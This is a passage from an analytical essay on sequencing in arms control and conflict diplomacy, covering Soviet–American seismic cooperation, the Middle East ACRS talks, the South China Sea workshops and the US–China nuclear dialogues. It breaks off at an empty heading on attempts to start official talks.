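Cooperation continued through the end of the Soviet moratorium, the visa dispute and the collapse of the Soviet Union, whereas the official plan for Obninsk had ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Relations were generally improving after 1985, so this was not the hardest test of whether cooperation would last. In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey joined the Soviet Academy in a permanent seismic programme, with plans for about 20 stations. By 1993 eleven were operating in the former Soviet Union.

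The partners moved on to subjects at least as sensitive. In 1987 Velikhov took Cochran and members of Congress to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the United States considered a treaty violation. The visitors found that it was in the wrong place but unsuited to managing a missile defence battle, and two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation. In July 1989 American scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, while a Soviet helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from up to 70 metres away. Cochran and Velikhov had agreed on this experiment during a flight home from Nevada. Supporters of starting with easy subjects hope for this kind of spillover, but in this case it began with a difficult subject.

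Governments took up the scientists' work unevenly. In 1989, Physics Today compared independent scientists to scouts who map technical ground that government experts can later occupy. That comparison fits the permanent seismic network, but it fits the threshold treaty less well, because the American government built its negotiating position around CORRTEX and in 1987 rejected a congressional proposal for 12 official seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

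The clearest change in conduct was the Soviet decision to admit the instruments. The scientists' part in ending the tests is harder to establish. Soviet testing in Kazakhstan stopped in October 1989, after two tests leaked radioactive material and set off a mass protest movement there. In the United States, after six years of effort in the Senate, the 1986 House measure led to a law that halted American testing in 1992 and required negotiations on a complete ban. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and France had already stopped testing. The negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The United States has never ratified it, but von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

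## The Middle East arms control talks of 1992 to 1995

The clearest recorded dispute over the order of topics arose in official talks. In October 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union brought Israel and its Arab neighbours to a peace conference in Madrid. This led to bilateral talks, in which Israel dealt with its neighbours separately over territory and peace, and to five region-wide working groups on shared problems such as water and refugees. One of these was the Arms Control and Regional Security group (ACRS), which the United States and Russia chaired. Israel, the Palestinians and about a dozen Arab governments sent delegations. Michael Yaffe, an American delegate, counts six plenary sessions and 31 expert meetings in 45 months. His account appears in *The Middle East* (2001), an issue of the journal of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

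The delegates were officials, but they worked partly as if in unofficial, or Track II, talks. They kept no joint record, decided by consensus and could stay out of any activity. At first they mostly listened to lectures on Cold War arms control. Some Arab delegations would not address the Israelis directly, so the chairs relayed each question and answer. Because nobody kept official records, *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (Notte and Kane, 2022) reconstructs the talks largely from interviews with 40 former delegates, whose memories were some thirty years old and sometimes conflicted.

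### Israel's order and Egypt's

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five member states promise not to acquire them. Egypt had joined the treaty and had been at peace with Israel since 1979. It wanted a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with the same obligations for every state.

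In the same UNIDIR issue, Nabil Fahmy, who led Egypt's delegation, called Israel's approach a "long corridor". Under this approach, the region would first need a comprehensive peace between governments, then peace between peoples. Arms control would begin only after that, first with confidence-building measures, then with conventional weapons and finally with weapons of mass destruction. Fahmy thought no serious government could accept an agenda built around one country's priorities. He also pointed out that Washington and Moscow had signed major arms treaties while they were still enemies.

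Israel had reasons for wanting to leave nuclear weapons until later. In 1992 it had a peace treaty only with Egypt, and Iraq had fired about 40 missiles at it the year before. Israel was small, and its planners had to allow for several Arab armies attacking together. Its delegates told Notte and Kane that starting with nuclear weapons would have been like building a house from the roof. They also feared a "slippery slope", in which any discussion of nuclear weapons would lead to growing pressure to disarm from a group where Arab states outnumbered Israel.

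Some of this reasoning has support from outside Israel. Peter Jones, who was the desk officer for ACRS in Canada's foreign ministry, argues in *The Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (2011) that states give up long-standing security policies because their relations have changed, so demanding this at the outset makes little sense. Fahmy's Cold War comparison also has a weakness, since the superpowers recognised each other and both had nuclear weapons. Another Egyptian delegate, discussing visits to military sites, rejected the Cold War as a model, saying that the Middle East had been in "a real war".

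### The two baskets

At the fourth plenary, in Moscow in November 1993, the Americans proposed dividing the work into two "baskets". In the conceptual basket, diplomats would discuss long-term aims, verification and the proposed weapons-free zone. In the operational basket, military and technical experts would draft practical measures, with an outside country helping on each. Canada helped with maritime questions, Turkey with military information, the Netherlands with communications and Australia with a regional security centre.

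Israel and Egypt accepted the division for opposite reasons. According to Notte and Kane, Israeli delegates hoped that smaller Arab states would gain a stake in the practical measures, leaving Egypt unable to block them. Egypt agreed on the understanding that the two baskets would advance together. To reassure Egypt and other Arab states, the parties also adopted the rule that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The rule removed much of the benefit of starting with easy subjects, because early agreements were supposed to wait for the rest.

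The experts worked quickly all the same.

| Measure | What the delegates produced | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea | Guidelines for ships and aircraft that meet at sea | No official use; some informal compliance possible |
| Search and rescue | A framework text, and a demonstration off Italy | No official use |
| Pre-notification | Procedures for announcing movements of at least 4,000 troops and 110 tanks | None |
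| Communications network | A temporary system, and plans for a permanent hub in Cairo | Temporary system ran from March 1995 to 1999; no hub in Cairo |
| Regional security centres | A nearly complete mandate for a centre in Amman, with branches in Tunis and Doha | None |

Yaffe writes that the parties "adopted" some of these texts, but Jones, Notte and Kane say the parties never formally adopted them. Probably Yaffe means approval by the working group and the others mean a binding decision by governments. Jones adds that some states informally followed some of the texts. A Canadian delegate remembered an Israeli admiral promising to order his commanders to follow the maritime rules whether or not anyone else did.

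The temporary network was the only item on the list to go into operation. It must have carried little traffic, because the notification agreement that would have given it regular use never took effect.

### The breakdown

The conceptual basket nearly produced a declaration of principles. At Doha in May 1994, Saudi Arabia objected that the draft put the region-wide talks ahead of the bilateral ones. By the plenary in Tunis that December, the Saudi objection had softened, but Egypt proposed a sentence saying that all parties in the region would join the NPT "in the near future". Israel refused. Yaffe recalls that the delegates had agreed on everything in the five-page statement except the paragraph on the weapons-free zone.

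The timing of Egypt's demand was tied to a conference in New York in April and May 1995, where members of the NPT had to decide whether to extend the treaty, which had entered into force in 1970 for 25 years. More than a year earlier, Feldman (1994), in *The Middle East Arms Control Agenda*, had warned that regional arms control was heading for a "collision of timetables". The United States wanted the treaty to continue indefinitely. Egyptian diplomats felt that an indefinite extension required them to accept permanent limits while Israel promised nothing, and once they agreed, they would lose a rare occasion when Washington needed their consent.

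In February 1995 Israel made what it considered a major concession by offering to begin discussing a nuclear-weapon-free zone two years after it had signed peace agreements with all its neighbours, including Iran and Iraq. According to Fahmy, a few weeks before the conference Foreign Minister Shimon Peres privately went further, offering that Israel would join the NPT one year after a comprehensive Arab–Israeli peace. Fahmy advised his own minister to reject the offer because he doubted that Peres had the authority to make it, and he says a promised letter of confirmation never came.

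The conference extended the treaty indefinitely and passed a resolution calling for practical steps towards a Middle East zone, but it did not settle the dispute in ACRS. In September 1995 experts met in Amman to work on the charter of the regional security centre, and one participant said Egyptian delegates "started putting poison pills" into the draft. This was the group's last formal meeting. Later that month Peres and his Egyptian counterpart agreed to preliminary discussions about possible talks on the zone, but in November an Israeli extremist murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. In December President Mubarak promised not to press Israel on the NPT for a year, but he still would not let ACRS go ahead unless it took up the zone.

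### Rival explanations

ACRS stopped meeting two months before Rabin's assassination, when, as Yaffe notes, the bilateral talks were still going well and the other four working groups were busy. This timing is evidence against the explanation given by many delegates, especially those from the smaller Arab states and from outside the region, who blame the decline of the wider peace process and point to Rabin's death and Benjamin Netanyahu's election in 1996. *The Middle East Arms Control and Regional Security Talks* (Jentleson, 1996), written by another American delegate, describes ACRS as going from leader to laggard among the groups.

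The decline helps explain why nobody revived the talks, but the agenda also remained an obstacle. When foreign ministers met in Moscow in February 2000 to restart the region-wide process, they set dates for the other four groups, but for ACRS they noted only that the parties first needed to agree on an agenda.

The absence of important states made a compromise harder to reach. Syria and Lebanon refused to attend until their own talks with Israel made progress, and the organisers did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya. Jones finds it difficult to imagine how a weapons-free zone could have succeeded without four of these states, all then suspected of having or seeking such weapons. But inviting everyone would probably have meant no talks at all, and most of the delegates Notte and Kane interviewed thought the smaller group was the only practical way to begin.

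Emily Landau, an Israeli scholar, doubts that the nuclear dispute is a sufficient explanation. In UNIDIR's *Arms Control in the Middle East* (2008), she points out that only Egypt treated the matter as urgent, even though it was at peace with Israel, while other Arab governments were content to continue with practical measures. She argues that Egypt saw ACRS as a threat to its leadership of the Arab world because smaller states were dealing with Israel directly and preparing to host new institutions. In her account, Egypt's campaign about Israeli nuclear weapons got those states to follow its lead again.

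Several American and Israeli delegates had the same impression, and even Syria reportedly complained to Washington in 1995 that Egyptian pressure was cornering Israel. But Landau concedes that Egypt never mentioned leadership in connection with ACRS. Egypt had also demanded nuclear parity in other forums for years, and a Palestinian delegate called its insistence "noble and necessary". Concern for its standing may well have made Egypt less flexible, but that does not show the demand was a pretext. The order of topics remains the best explanation of why ACRS stopped when it did.

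### Postponement without a date

Egypt's complaint applies to any agenda that starts with easy subjects. A party content with the status quo never has to refuse to discuss the hard subject. It can agree that the subject is important, set conditions for discussing it, and work diligently on everything else in the meantime. The easy work may benefit that party and also makes it hard for anyone to say the talks have failed. In ACRS, Israel gained contacts with governments that did not recognise it, without changing its nuclear policy. Notte and Kane conclude that Israel viewed the division into baskets as a way to advance regional security "while stalling on arms control".

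Israel's conditions also depended on states outside the talks. Iran rejected Israel's existence and did not take part in ACRS, so it could block the discussion indefinitely. Even if Israel's offer of February 1995 was entirely sincere, nobody could have predicted in which decade the discussion would begin.

Some evidence points the other way. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and in July it attended a verification workshop in Cairo that covered nuclear issues. A senior Egyptian diplomat remembered this as the one time he had hoped for slow progress. He suspected that the Israelis then decided they were on the slippery slope after all.

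As signalling theory would predict, the easy measures could not show whether Israel really wanted peace before giving up its weapons or meant to keep them forever. Egypt's demand was a way to find out. According to Jones, Egypt asked Israel to at least accept a specific date or set of conditions for joining the NPT. Fahmy did not object to gradual steps, or to deferring some issues, as long as the parties tied them to an agreed end. Egypt accepted easy measures at the start of the talks but objected to an order that committed Israel to nothing later.

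Egypt withheld its consent to the practical measures because it had little else to bargain with, but it got no nuclear concession in return. The region's navies lost a set of rules for avoiding collisions, which would have been useful whatever happened to the NPT. An Egyptian delegate later said that Egypt could have moved forward on some of the measures if Israel had accepted references to nuclear issues and Palestinian self-determination in the declaration. Israelis blamed Egypt for not exploring their long-term offer. Both sides complained that the United States had failed to press the other.

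### Results

ACRS continued to meet despite violence in the region, holding talks in Turkey and Qatar in the spring of 1994, soon after an Israeli gunman killed 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron. The talks later ended because members could not agree on what to discuss.

The practical measures also failed to lead to progress on harder subjects. Instead, as the measures multiplied, Egyptian diplomats felt that they were "being taken for a ride" and became less willing to continue. Personal relations did improve. When David Ivry, the retired air force general who led the Israeli delegation, flew to Doha over Saudi Arabia, the Egyptian pilot reportedly invited him into the cockpit. But an American delegate recalled that in the conceptual basket "it was almost as though we were starting over in each meeting".

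Governments took up a little of the work. Delegates credit ACRS with improving the relations behind the Israeli–Jordanian peace treaty of 1994, which committed both countries to creating a regional security conference on the European model. The Oslo accords had already done much to advance those negotiations, so ACRS probably made only a modest contribution. Some foreign ministries set up arms control offices, but Yaffe reports that by 2001 the officials trained in those years had virtually disappeared from most of them. Apart from the temporary network and perhaps the admiral's orders, there is hardly any change in conduct to report, and no state limited any of its weapons.

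### Track II before and after the collapse

Unofficial meetings had accompanied ACRS from the start. Most of the early ones aimed to get official talks going, and once those talks began, few organisers saw what more the meetings could add. After 1995 the unofficial meetings became a substitute for the official talks. Yaffe, who coordinated the American government's support for the unofficial meetings, counts more than thirty projects by 2001, with over 750 participants, about 200 of them from the armed forces. Many of these meetings were closer to Track 1.5, because serving officials attended. Iranians, Syrians and Lebanese attended as well.

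These projects preserved contacts, expertise and ideas. Organisers produced Arabic reference works on arms control and ran training courses. A group at DePaul University in Illinois brought together a few Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians to discuss the nuclear question itself. SIPRI's *Towards a Regional Security Regime for the Middle East*, the work of experts from across the region, proposed common rules of conduct that would let different issues advance at different speeds.

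One project did move from an easy subject to a harder one. In 1992 seismologists from the region began cooperating, with American help, to reduce losses from earthquakes. In 1995 they added the aim of building a shared database that would help to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. Spillover is more dependable when, as in this case, the second task needs much the same data and skills as the first. The second task also required little of the governments, since detecting tests does not require a state to reveal weapons it already has.

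As Jones explains in UNIDIR's 2008 issue, the American scholar Dalia Dassa Kaye sees three jobs for such meetings, usually done in this order: introducing influential people to new ideas about security, adapting those ideas to the region, and carrying them into official policy. Jones found plenty of the first two but could not say that the results had entered mainstream debate. Yaffe suggests that officials may have felt comfortable at these meetings because nothing said there could change the immediate situation. Official contact on regional arms control resumed only in 2013, when Israeli and Arab diplomats met in Switzerland for five rounds of consultations, which also failed.

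## The South China Sea workshops from 1990

The South China Sea workshops are the purest case of starting with easy topics among the seven processes. The organisers of this unofficial process set the central dispute aside almost at once, and officials from the rival governments are still meeting more than 36 years later. The Middle East talks, by contrast, ended because Egypt would not postpone discussion of Israel's nuclear weapons.

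The dispute is over two groups of islets, rocks and reefs: the Paracels and, farther south, the Spratlys. China holds the Paracels, but Vietnam also claims them. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia each occupy some of the Spratlys, and Brunei claims waters nearby. Hardly anyone could live on these features, but they lie near major shipping routes, and owning them might bring rights to fish and oil. In 1988 Chinese and Vietnamese forces clashed in the Spratlys, and more than 70 people died.

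### How sovereignty left the agenda

Hasjim Djalal, an Indonesian diplomat who had helped negotiate the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, wanted to prevent another clash. Indonesia claimed none of the islands, so it could act as host. In 1989 he visited the capitals of the other five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Djalal (2000) recalls in *South China Sea Island Disputes* that almost everyone wanted something done, but they feared the territorial disputes would get in the way and preferred an informal start. He decided to look for any subject, however small, on which all sides could cooperate.

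Ian Townsend-Gault, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, helped plan the workshops and secured Canadian government funding. In his chapter of Pacific Forum CSIS's *Preventive Diplomacy* (2002), he explains that Canada was acceptable because it had no colonial past and no large navy in the region. Government and military officials attended in a private capacity, alongside academics. The organisers called this Track II, but it fits the usual definition of Track 1.5, and Antara News, Indonesia's state news agency, has used that label more recently.

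The first workshop, held in Bali in January 1990, had sovereignty on its agenda. Djalal gave each of the six ASEAN members a topic to lead. According to his own summary, *South China Sea 2nd track diplomacy* (Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, 2011), Malaysia took territory and sovereignty, and Singapore took political and security issues. The other topics were marine research and the environment, navigation safety, resources, and institutions for cooperation.

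China, Taiwan, Vietnam and Laos joined at the second workshop, in Bandung in July 1991. The organisers gave each participant five minutes to state a view on the Spratlys and Paracels and allowed no discussion. After several meetings, the sessions on sovereignty and security stalled because the participants did not want to continue them. Townsend-Gault concluded that putting sovereignty on the agenda would be pointless, since people would either stay away or repeat positions that everyone already knew.

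*Managing potential conflicts in the South China Sea*, a paper on the 1993 meetings, describes the assumption behind the rest of the agenda, which was that the territorial disputes could not end unless the parties first cooperated on matters such as navigation and the environment. The organisers could support this approach by citing the Law of the Sea Convention, under which states around a semi-enclosed sea were already expected to cooperate.

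### Projects agreed and projects carried out

Starting in 1993, the participants set up five technical working groups. By the end of 1996, the group on marine research had met five times and the group on navigation safety twice. The groups on environmental protection, legal matters and resources had met only once each.

The participants agreed on projects more readily than they carried them out. The record below comes from Djalal's accounts, the *Statement of the 20th Workshop* (2010) by the Workshop on Managing Potential Conflicts in the South China Sea, and National Sun Yat-Sen University's *A Summary Report of the 2014 MAOGRG Workshop on Marine Biodiversity Study*.

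| Project | Agreed or proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity survey | 1994 | One voyage, around Indonesia's Anambas Islands, in 2002 |
| Monitoring of tides and sea level | 1995 | In 2010 the experts held their sixth meeting and were still updating a list of contacts |
| Shared marine database | 1995 | China was maintaining a website by 2010 |
| Search and rescue, and piracy | 1995 | Malaysia presented a project initiative in 2010 |
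| Second voyage, around Palawan in the Philippines | Planned for 2004 | The Philippines turned it into an official project |
| Voyage in the northern part of the sea | 2004 | None by the end of 2014 |
| Training network (SEA-NET) | 2009 | China and Taiwan took turns running it from 2010 to 2014, for 44 visiting scientists and 41 trainees |

The Anambas voyage took eight years to arrange. *Biodiversity And Diplomacy On The High Seas* (Sivasothi and Tan, 2002) reports that scientists in Singapore wrote the proposal in 1999 and the workshop adopted it in March 2001. A year later an Indonesian research ship set out with 29 researchers, including some from China, Taiwan, Vietnam and the Philippines. They sampled about 60 sites in ten days and found half a dozen new species.

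They sampled undisputed waters. Some participants had worried that marine research might affect their claims, so Indonesia offered its own islands, the Anambas. The worry has a legal basis, because under the convention a coastal state controls marine research within its exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from its shore. A Vietnamese biologist who asked China for permission to count fish near a disputed reef would be treating the water as Chinese. Even a technical survey like the one off the Anambas would therefore raise the question of sovereignty if it were done off the Spratlys.

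The attempts to move north show how firm this limit was. In 2004 the workshop encouraged participants from China, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam to consider a survey in the northern part of the sea. In 2006 the Chinese and Vietnamese participants said they were not ready. Djalal raised the idea again in 2012, but no one submitted a proposal to the next workshop. By 2014 he was suggesting the waters around Hainan or Pratas, because no Southeast Asian country disputed those islands.

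Vietnam and the Philippines, both claimants, achieved more outside the workshops. In the Taiwanese university's report, the Vietnamese marine scientist Nguyen Chu Hoi describes four joint cruises that the two countries sent through the Spratlys between 1996 and 2007. The idea came from a meeting between their leaders in December 1995, so the scientists began working in disputed waters only after the leaders concerned had decided to let them. The two governments later held three meetings with China about including it. The three agreed on aims, staff and data sharing, but apparently not on the route, the survey area or the type of ship, and they have not met on the subject since 2009.

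### Paying for the meetings after 2001

Canada provided the core funding from 1989 to 2001. The participants then took over the costs, so the workshops did not end when they lost their sponsor, as the American–Chinese nuclear talks did. Djalal notes in his *Foreword* to the results of the Anambas expedition that the participants also paid for the voyage through voluntary contributions.

In October 2010, a fund that helped poorer participants attend the workshops held about $104,000. Vietnam had recently given $5,000 and Taiwan $10,000, and China was about to send $20,000. These small contributions show that the governments wanted the meetings to continue, but they are weak evidence that the governments were willing to make concessions.

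Indonesia has hosted a workshop in most years since 1990. The 20th, in November 2010, had 59 participants. The 35th took place in Jakarta in September 2026, according to *Indonesia Fasilitasi Dialog untuk Menjaga Perdamaian di Laut Tiongkok Selatan* (Mandasari, 2026).

### Military restraint, joint development and official talks

At the fifth workshop, in 1994, participants discussed a promise not to expand the military presence in the disputed area. Many supported it, but a few said that this was not a matter for the workshop. A few months later, in February 1995, the Philippines discovered that China had occupied Mischief Reef. At the next workshop, participants discussed contacts between the military commanders responsible for the Spratlys, and some raised the same objection. Djalal does not name the objectors, but he describes China as taking a similar position, that the workshops were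 themselves a confidence-building measure and should not discuss others.

The workshops got a little further on joint development, in which rivals share the resources of a disputed area without first deciding who owns it. The resources group met in July 1993 and asked Vietnam to coordinate studies of minerals, Indonesia of oil and gas, and Thailand of fisheries. Djalal thought the idea meant little unless the parties agreed on a zone, a subject, a mechanism and a list of members. When he privately proposed a zone, some claimants were happy with it, others had reservations, and one refused to discuss it. China's prime minister had offered to shelve sovereignty in favour of joint development, but Djalal suspected that China wanted to share only the resources of areas claimed by the other side. Antara News' *Prabowo renews South China Sea joint development proposal to China* (2026) reports that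 Indonesia's president was still proposing joint development in December 2026.

The governments Djalal consulted in 1989 wanted the talks to be informal, at least at first, which left official talks open for later. China was willing to discuss the sea informally with ASEAN but refused to do so formally. It insisted on settling each territorial dispute with the other claimant alone, which suited China as the strongest party. Djalal adds that China seemed to think the workshops had gone too far, too fast, and wanted fewer meetings.

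### The declaration of 2002

In November 2002 China and the ASEAN states signed the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea. They promised to settle disputes peacefully and to avoid activities that would complicate them, such as occupying empty reefs. They also listed subjects for cooperation, including environmental protection, marine research, navigation safety, and search and rescue.

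The documents give some support to the organisers' claim that they prepared the way for this declaration. In 1991 participants in the Bandung workshop issued a statement rejecting force and urging the parties to "exercise self restraint in order not to complicate the situation". ASEAN's foreign ministers made a similar declaration a year later and acknowledged the workshop's contribution to understanding the issues. The subjects for cooperation in the 2002 text closely match those of the working groups. Townsend-Gault says that officials used the legal group's work in trying to draft a regional code of conduct, and Pradt, in *Assessment China–ASEAN relations*, finds that draft proposals from the workshops entered official negotiations. Such proposals passed easily because some of the workshop participants were officials.

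The workshops are a less convincing explanation of why governments acted. By Djalal's own account, the ASEAN declaration of 1992 followed a Chinese law that reaffirmed its claims and a Chinese licence for oil exploration far from China's coast. After the discovery at Mischief Reef, ASEAN issued another statement, and China and the Philippines agreed on a bilateral code of conduct. Relations were also improving more generally. Weissmann (2015), in *The South China Sea*, finds positive changes in the conflict between 1991 and 2007. The workshops probably contributed some of the wording of the 2002 declaration, while Chinese moves at sea and China's wish for better relations with its neighbours motivated governments to act.

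The declaration was not binding, and within weeks of the signing Emmers (2002) called it a missed opportunity in *ASEAN, China and the South China Sea*. The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013, and between 2013 and 2016 China built large artificial islands in the Spratlys. Eurasia Review's *Duty To Cooperate And Practical Cooperation In The South China Sea* attributes the declaration's collapse to these two developments, but credits it with some restraint in the early years. In 2016 the arbitral tribunal ruled for the Philippines, and China and Taiwan rejected the ruling. The binding code meant to follow the declaration remains unfinished. Antara News' *Indonesia, China urge finalization of South China Sea Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that Indonesia and China were still promising to speed it up in August 2026.

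### The organisers' defence

Townsend-Gault rejected the charge that the workshops were a "talking shop". In 1989 some of the governments around the sea had little or no contact with one another, and he thought getting them to discuss such a sensitive matter at all was an achievement. Participants learned that their rivals had much the same concerns and held their positions just as sincerely. Senior officials attended and argued vigorously, which he also saw as a sign that their governments took the meetings seriously.

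Shared knowledge was another benefit. Townsend-Gault knew of no independent data to support the widespread belief that the Spratlys were rich in oil. He thought the fishery was a better reason for concern, because some 500 million people lived along the coasts and depended on the sea for food. A joint survey could in principle weaken the case for confrontation over oil that may not exist, but the group responsible for studying resources made almost no progress.

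Contact was most valuable in the early years. Vietnam joined ASEAN in 1995, and China and ASEAN developed regular official meetings, so most participants could soon talk elsewhere, but Taiwan could not. Song, a Taiwanese legal scholar, describes the workshops as the only regional forum on the South China Sea where officials from Taiwan and China can meet regularly. Taiwan and China's joint training programme would have been difficult to arrange in an official setting.

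Indonesia's deputy foreign minister still defends a "habit of cooperation" as a way to keep communication open (Antara News, *Indonesia urges habit of cooperation to keep South China Sea peace*, 2026). This is a reasonable aim, but more modest than the hope that cooperation would create the conditions for a settlement.

### The four tests

The workshops proved durable, continuing after the occupation of Mischief Reef and the end of Canadian funding. The Jakarta Post's *SCS workshop produces cooperation agreements* (2016) reported a successful meeting only four months after the tribunal's ruling. Their limited agenda must have helped, since it gave governments little reason to walk out.

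The workshops did not progress to harder subjects. Their agenda included sovereignty and security in 1990 but later became easier. *Technical cooperation could ease tension* (The Jakarta Post, 2018) reports that an Indonesian deputy minister opened the 28th workshop by recommending cooperation on marine databases, biodiversity and sea level, the same three projects that participants had approved by 1995. Such work was unlikely to lead to cooperation on the territorial dispute, because measuring sea level does not depend on who owns the Spratly Islands. Technical cooperation can evidently last for decades without extending to the central dispute.

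Starting with sovereignty would not necessarily have worked better for Djalal. The participants had shown that they would not discuss it, and the arbitration, which addressed maritime rights directly, did not change China's position. A promise not to occupy or fortify more reefs would have been a more realistic test of whether the process could advance, but an attempt to secure one failed in 1994.

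Governments took up some of the workshops' language, so the process partly passes the third test. Evidence of changed conduct is much weaker. Around 2009, Djalal said there had been no armed conflict since 1988 and no recent major expansion in the disputed area, but the island-building began a few years later. *Back on Track (II)* (2026), a study of Canadian policy, describes renewed militarization of the disputed waters.

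Djalal (2011) found in *Lessons learned at the SCS workshop process (Part 1 of 3)* that technical cooperation was easier than sharing resources, which was easier than settling sovereignty. But in *Lessons learned at the SCS workshop process (Part 3 of 3)*, Djalal (2011) urged governments to settle their boundaries as soon as possible, because their positions harden the longer they wait.

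## The US–China nuclear dialogues of 2004 to 2019

American and Chinese nuclear experts met in a series of Track 1.5 dialogues between 2004 and 2019. Unlike the South China Sea workshops, these meetings could not leave out the central dispute, because they were held to discuss the two countries' nuclear forces. The experts spent much of the first four or five years on definitions. They learned a great deal about each other's thinking, but the official talks that the American government hoped for never followed.

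*Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), published after the series ended, contains separate assessments by American and Chinese participants. Brad Roberts, who had attended most of the meetings and worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, wrote one of the American papers, and Lewis Dunn, a former arms control official, wrote the other. The Chinese papers are by Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, and Li Bin, a Tsinghua University professor who once directed arms control work at a nuclear weapons institute.

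The experts met 22 times, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Serving officers and officials attended in a private capacity, alongside academics and retired commanders, but participants were not entirely free to speak their minds. The organisers consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand about what messages to convey, according to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), a review by David Santoro, who helped organise the meetings, and Robert Gromoll, a former State Department official who attended many of them.

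The Beijing meetings were larger and had more senior participants, and the Chinese hosts also arranged for the Americans to meet generals and diplomats. The Hawaii meetings had more academics and more time for concepts and simulated crises.

### Starting with definitions

At the first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, 29 participants worked through formal papers, with questions after each. The Chinese delegates kept to prepared talking points, and Roberts concedes that the Americans also recited positions everyone knew. The Second Artillery, which operated China's nuclear missiles, did not take part.

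The experts had not planned to begin with vocabulary, but turned to it when they noticed that they were talking past each other (Santoro, 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). Chinese participants disliked the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them, so American talk of strengthening deterrence alarmed them. "Strategic stability" caused more trouble. To the Americans it meant that neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to start an arms race. The Chinese applied it to the whole relationship, including whether the United States would make room for a rising China. An American proposal to preserve strategic stability could therefore sound to them like a proposal to stop China from rising.

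Each side wanted to discuss the other's most sensitive subject first and delay discussion of its own. Chinese participants asked for easier subjects, such as nuclear terrorism, civil nuclear energy and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and vetoed a session on how a crisis might escalate. But in almost every meeting they also pressed the Americans to accept that China could retaliate against a nuclear attack, which was as hard a subject as any.

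### A wider agenda from 2009

The Beijing meetings became roughly annual in 2009 and grew to more than 80 people. Participants included officers from the Chinese general staff, diplomats, weapons scientists and former commanders of US nuclear forces. Officers from the Second Artillery sat along the back wall at first, but later moved to the table and presented papers.

The two sides added subjects and got further on some than on others.

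| Subject | What the participants achieved | What stayed blocked |
|---|---|---|
| China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first | Chinese participants described an internal review of the policy | An American promise of the same kind |
| Crisis management | The Chinese veto gave way to exercises about invented countries, or India and Pakistan | Taiwan, and plans for a collapse of North Korea |
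| Space and cyber weapons | Both sides saw that attacks on satellites could escalate | Official talks on space |
| Verification | The Americans explained how inspections work, and some Chinese asked to observe them | China's entry into arms control negotiations |
| China's arsenal | Hu Side, a leading weapons scientist, gave a briefing on its modernisation | Its size and planned growth |
| Missile defence | The Americans gave a technical briefing on a system meant for South Korea | Any limit on American defences |
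| Mutual vulnerability | Senior Americans privately called it a fact | An American statement accepting it |

The discussion of satellites revealed a misunderstanding about escalation. Some Chinese participants reasoned that the United States relied so heavily on satellites that it would have to back down if it lost them early in a conflict. The Americans replied that attacking the satellites would be highly escalatory and might in some circumstances even justify a nuclear response. Santoro and Gromoll report that the Chinese participants seemed incredulous. A military plan based on that misunderstanding could have been catastrophic, and a workshop on an uncontroversial subject probably would not have uncovered it.

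The two sides differed least on nuclear security, the protection of nuclear materials from theft and sabotage. They added it to the agenda in these years, but it did not remain a regular topic. Roberts explains that the governments were already so active on it in official talks that unofficial discussion became sensitive. An unofficial dialogue may have little to add on a subject that is easy enough for governments to handle themselves.

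It is hard to say how much the slow start contributed to the better years. Santoro and Gromoll think participants needed three to five years to gain confidence in one another. Yao credits politics, chiefly President Obama's support for nuclear disarmament and a 2010 policy review that reduced the role of nuclear weapons. Both explanations fit an improvement around 2009. Chinese participants began to argue about the no-first-use policy in front of the Americans in 2008, before Obama took office, which supports Santoro and Gromoll's explanation. But relations had also been stable under President Bush, so the participants never had to get to know each other in a really hostile climate.

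### The blocked questions

Two countries are mutually vulnerable if each can still inflict unacceptable damage after the other has struck first. China wanted the United States to accept openly that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. The Americans answered that no president could say so to Congress, or to allies such as Japan that rely on American nuclear protection. Some policymakers in Washington also feared that Chinese leaders would take such a statement as appeasement and act more boldly in a crisis.

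Missile defence was part of the same dispute. The Americans said their systems could stop a few missiles from North Korea but not a large Chinese attack. Chinese analysts objected that China did not plan a large attack. China relied on its ability to retaliate, and the American assurance did not cover retaliation with the few warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 warheads able to reach the United States and an American first strike destroys 90. A defence able to stop ten warheads would make little difference against 100, but it could stop all ten that were left.

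China relied on secrecy to reduce this danger, because an enemy that does not know how many missiles China has, or where they are, cannot be sure of destroying them. Chinese delegates therefore refused to discuss how large the arsenal was or was likely to be in ten or fifteen years. One compared American requests to those of a guest who asks to look in the bedroom closets. The Americans argued that secrecy encouraged them to plan for the worst. They thought openness would produce trust, but the Chinese wanted trust before they would be more open.

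Li Bin suggests a package approach in which the two countries exchange assurances. The United States could say that it does not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China could say that it does not intend to match the number of American weapons. Participants in the dialogues came close to offering both assurances informally. Americans called vulnerability an objective fact, and Chinese experts said that Beijing would not seek parity. But no participant could commit a government to either statement.

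### Attempts to start official talks

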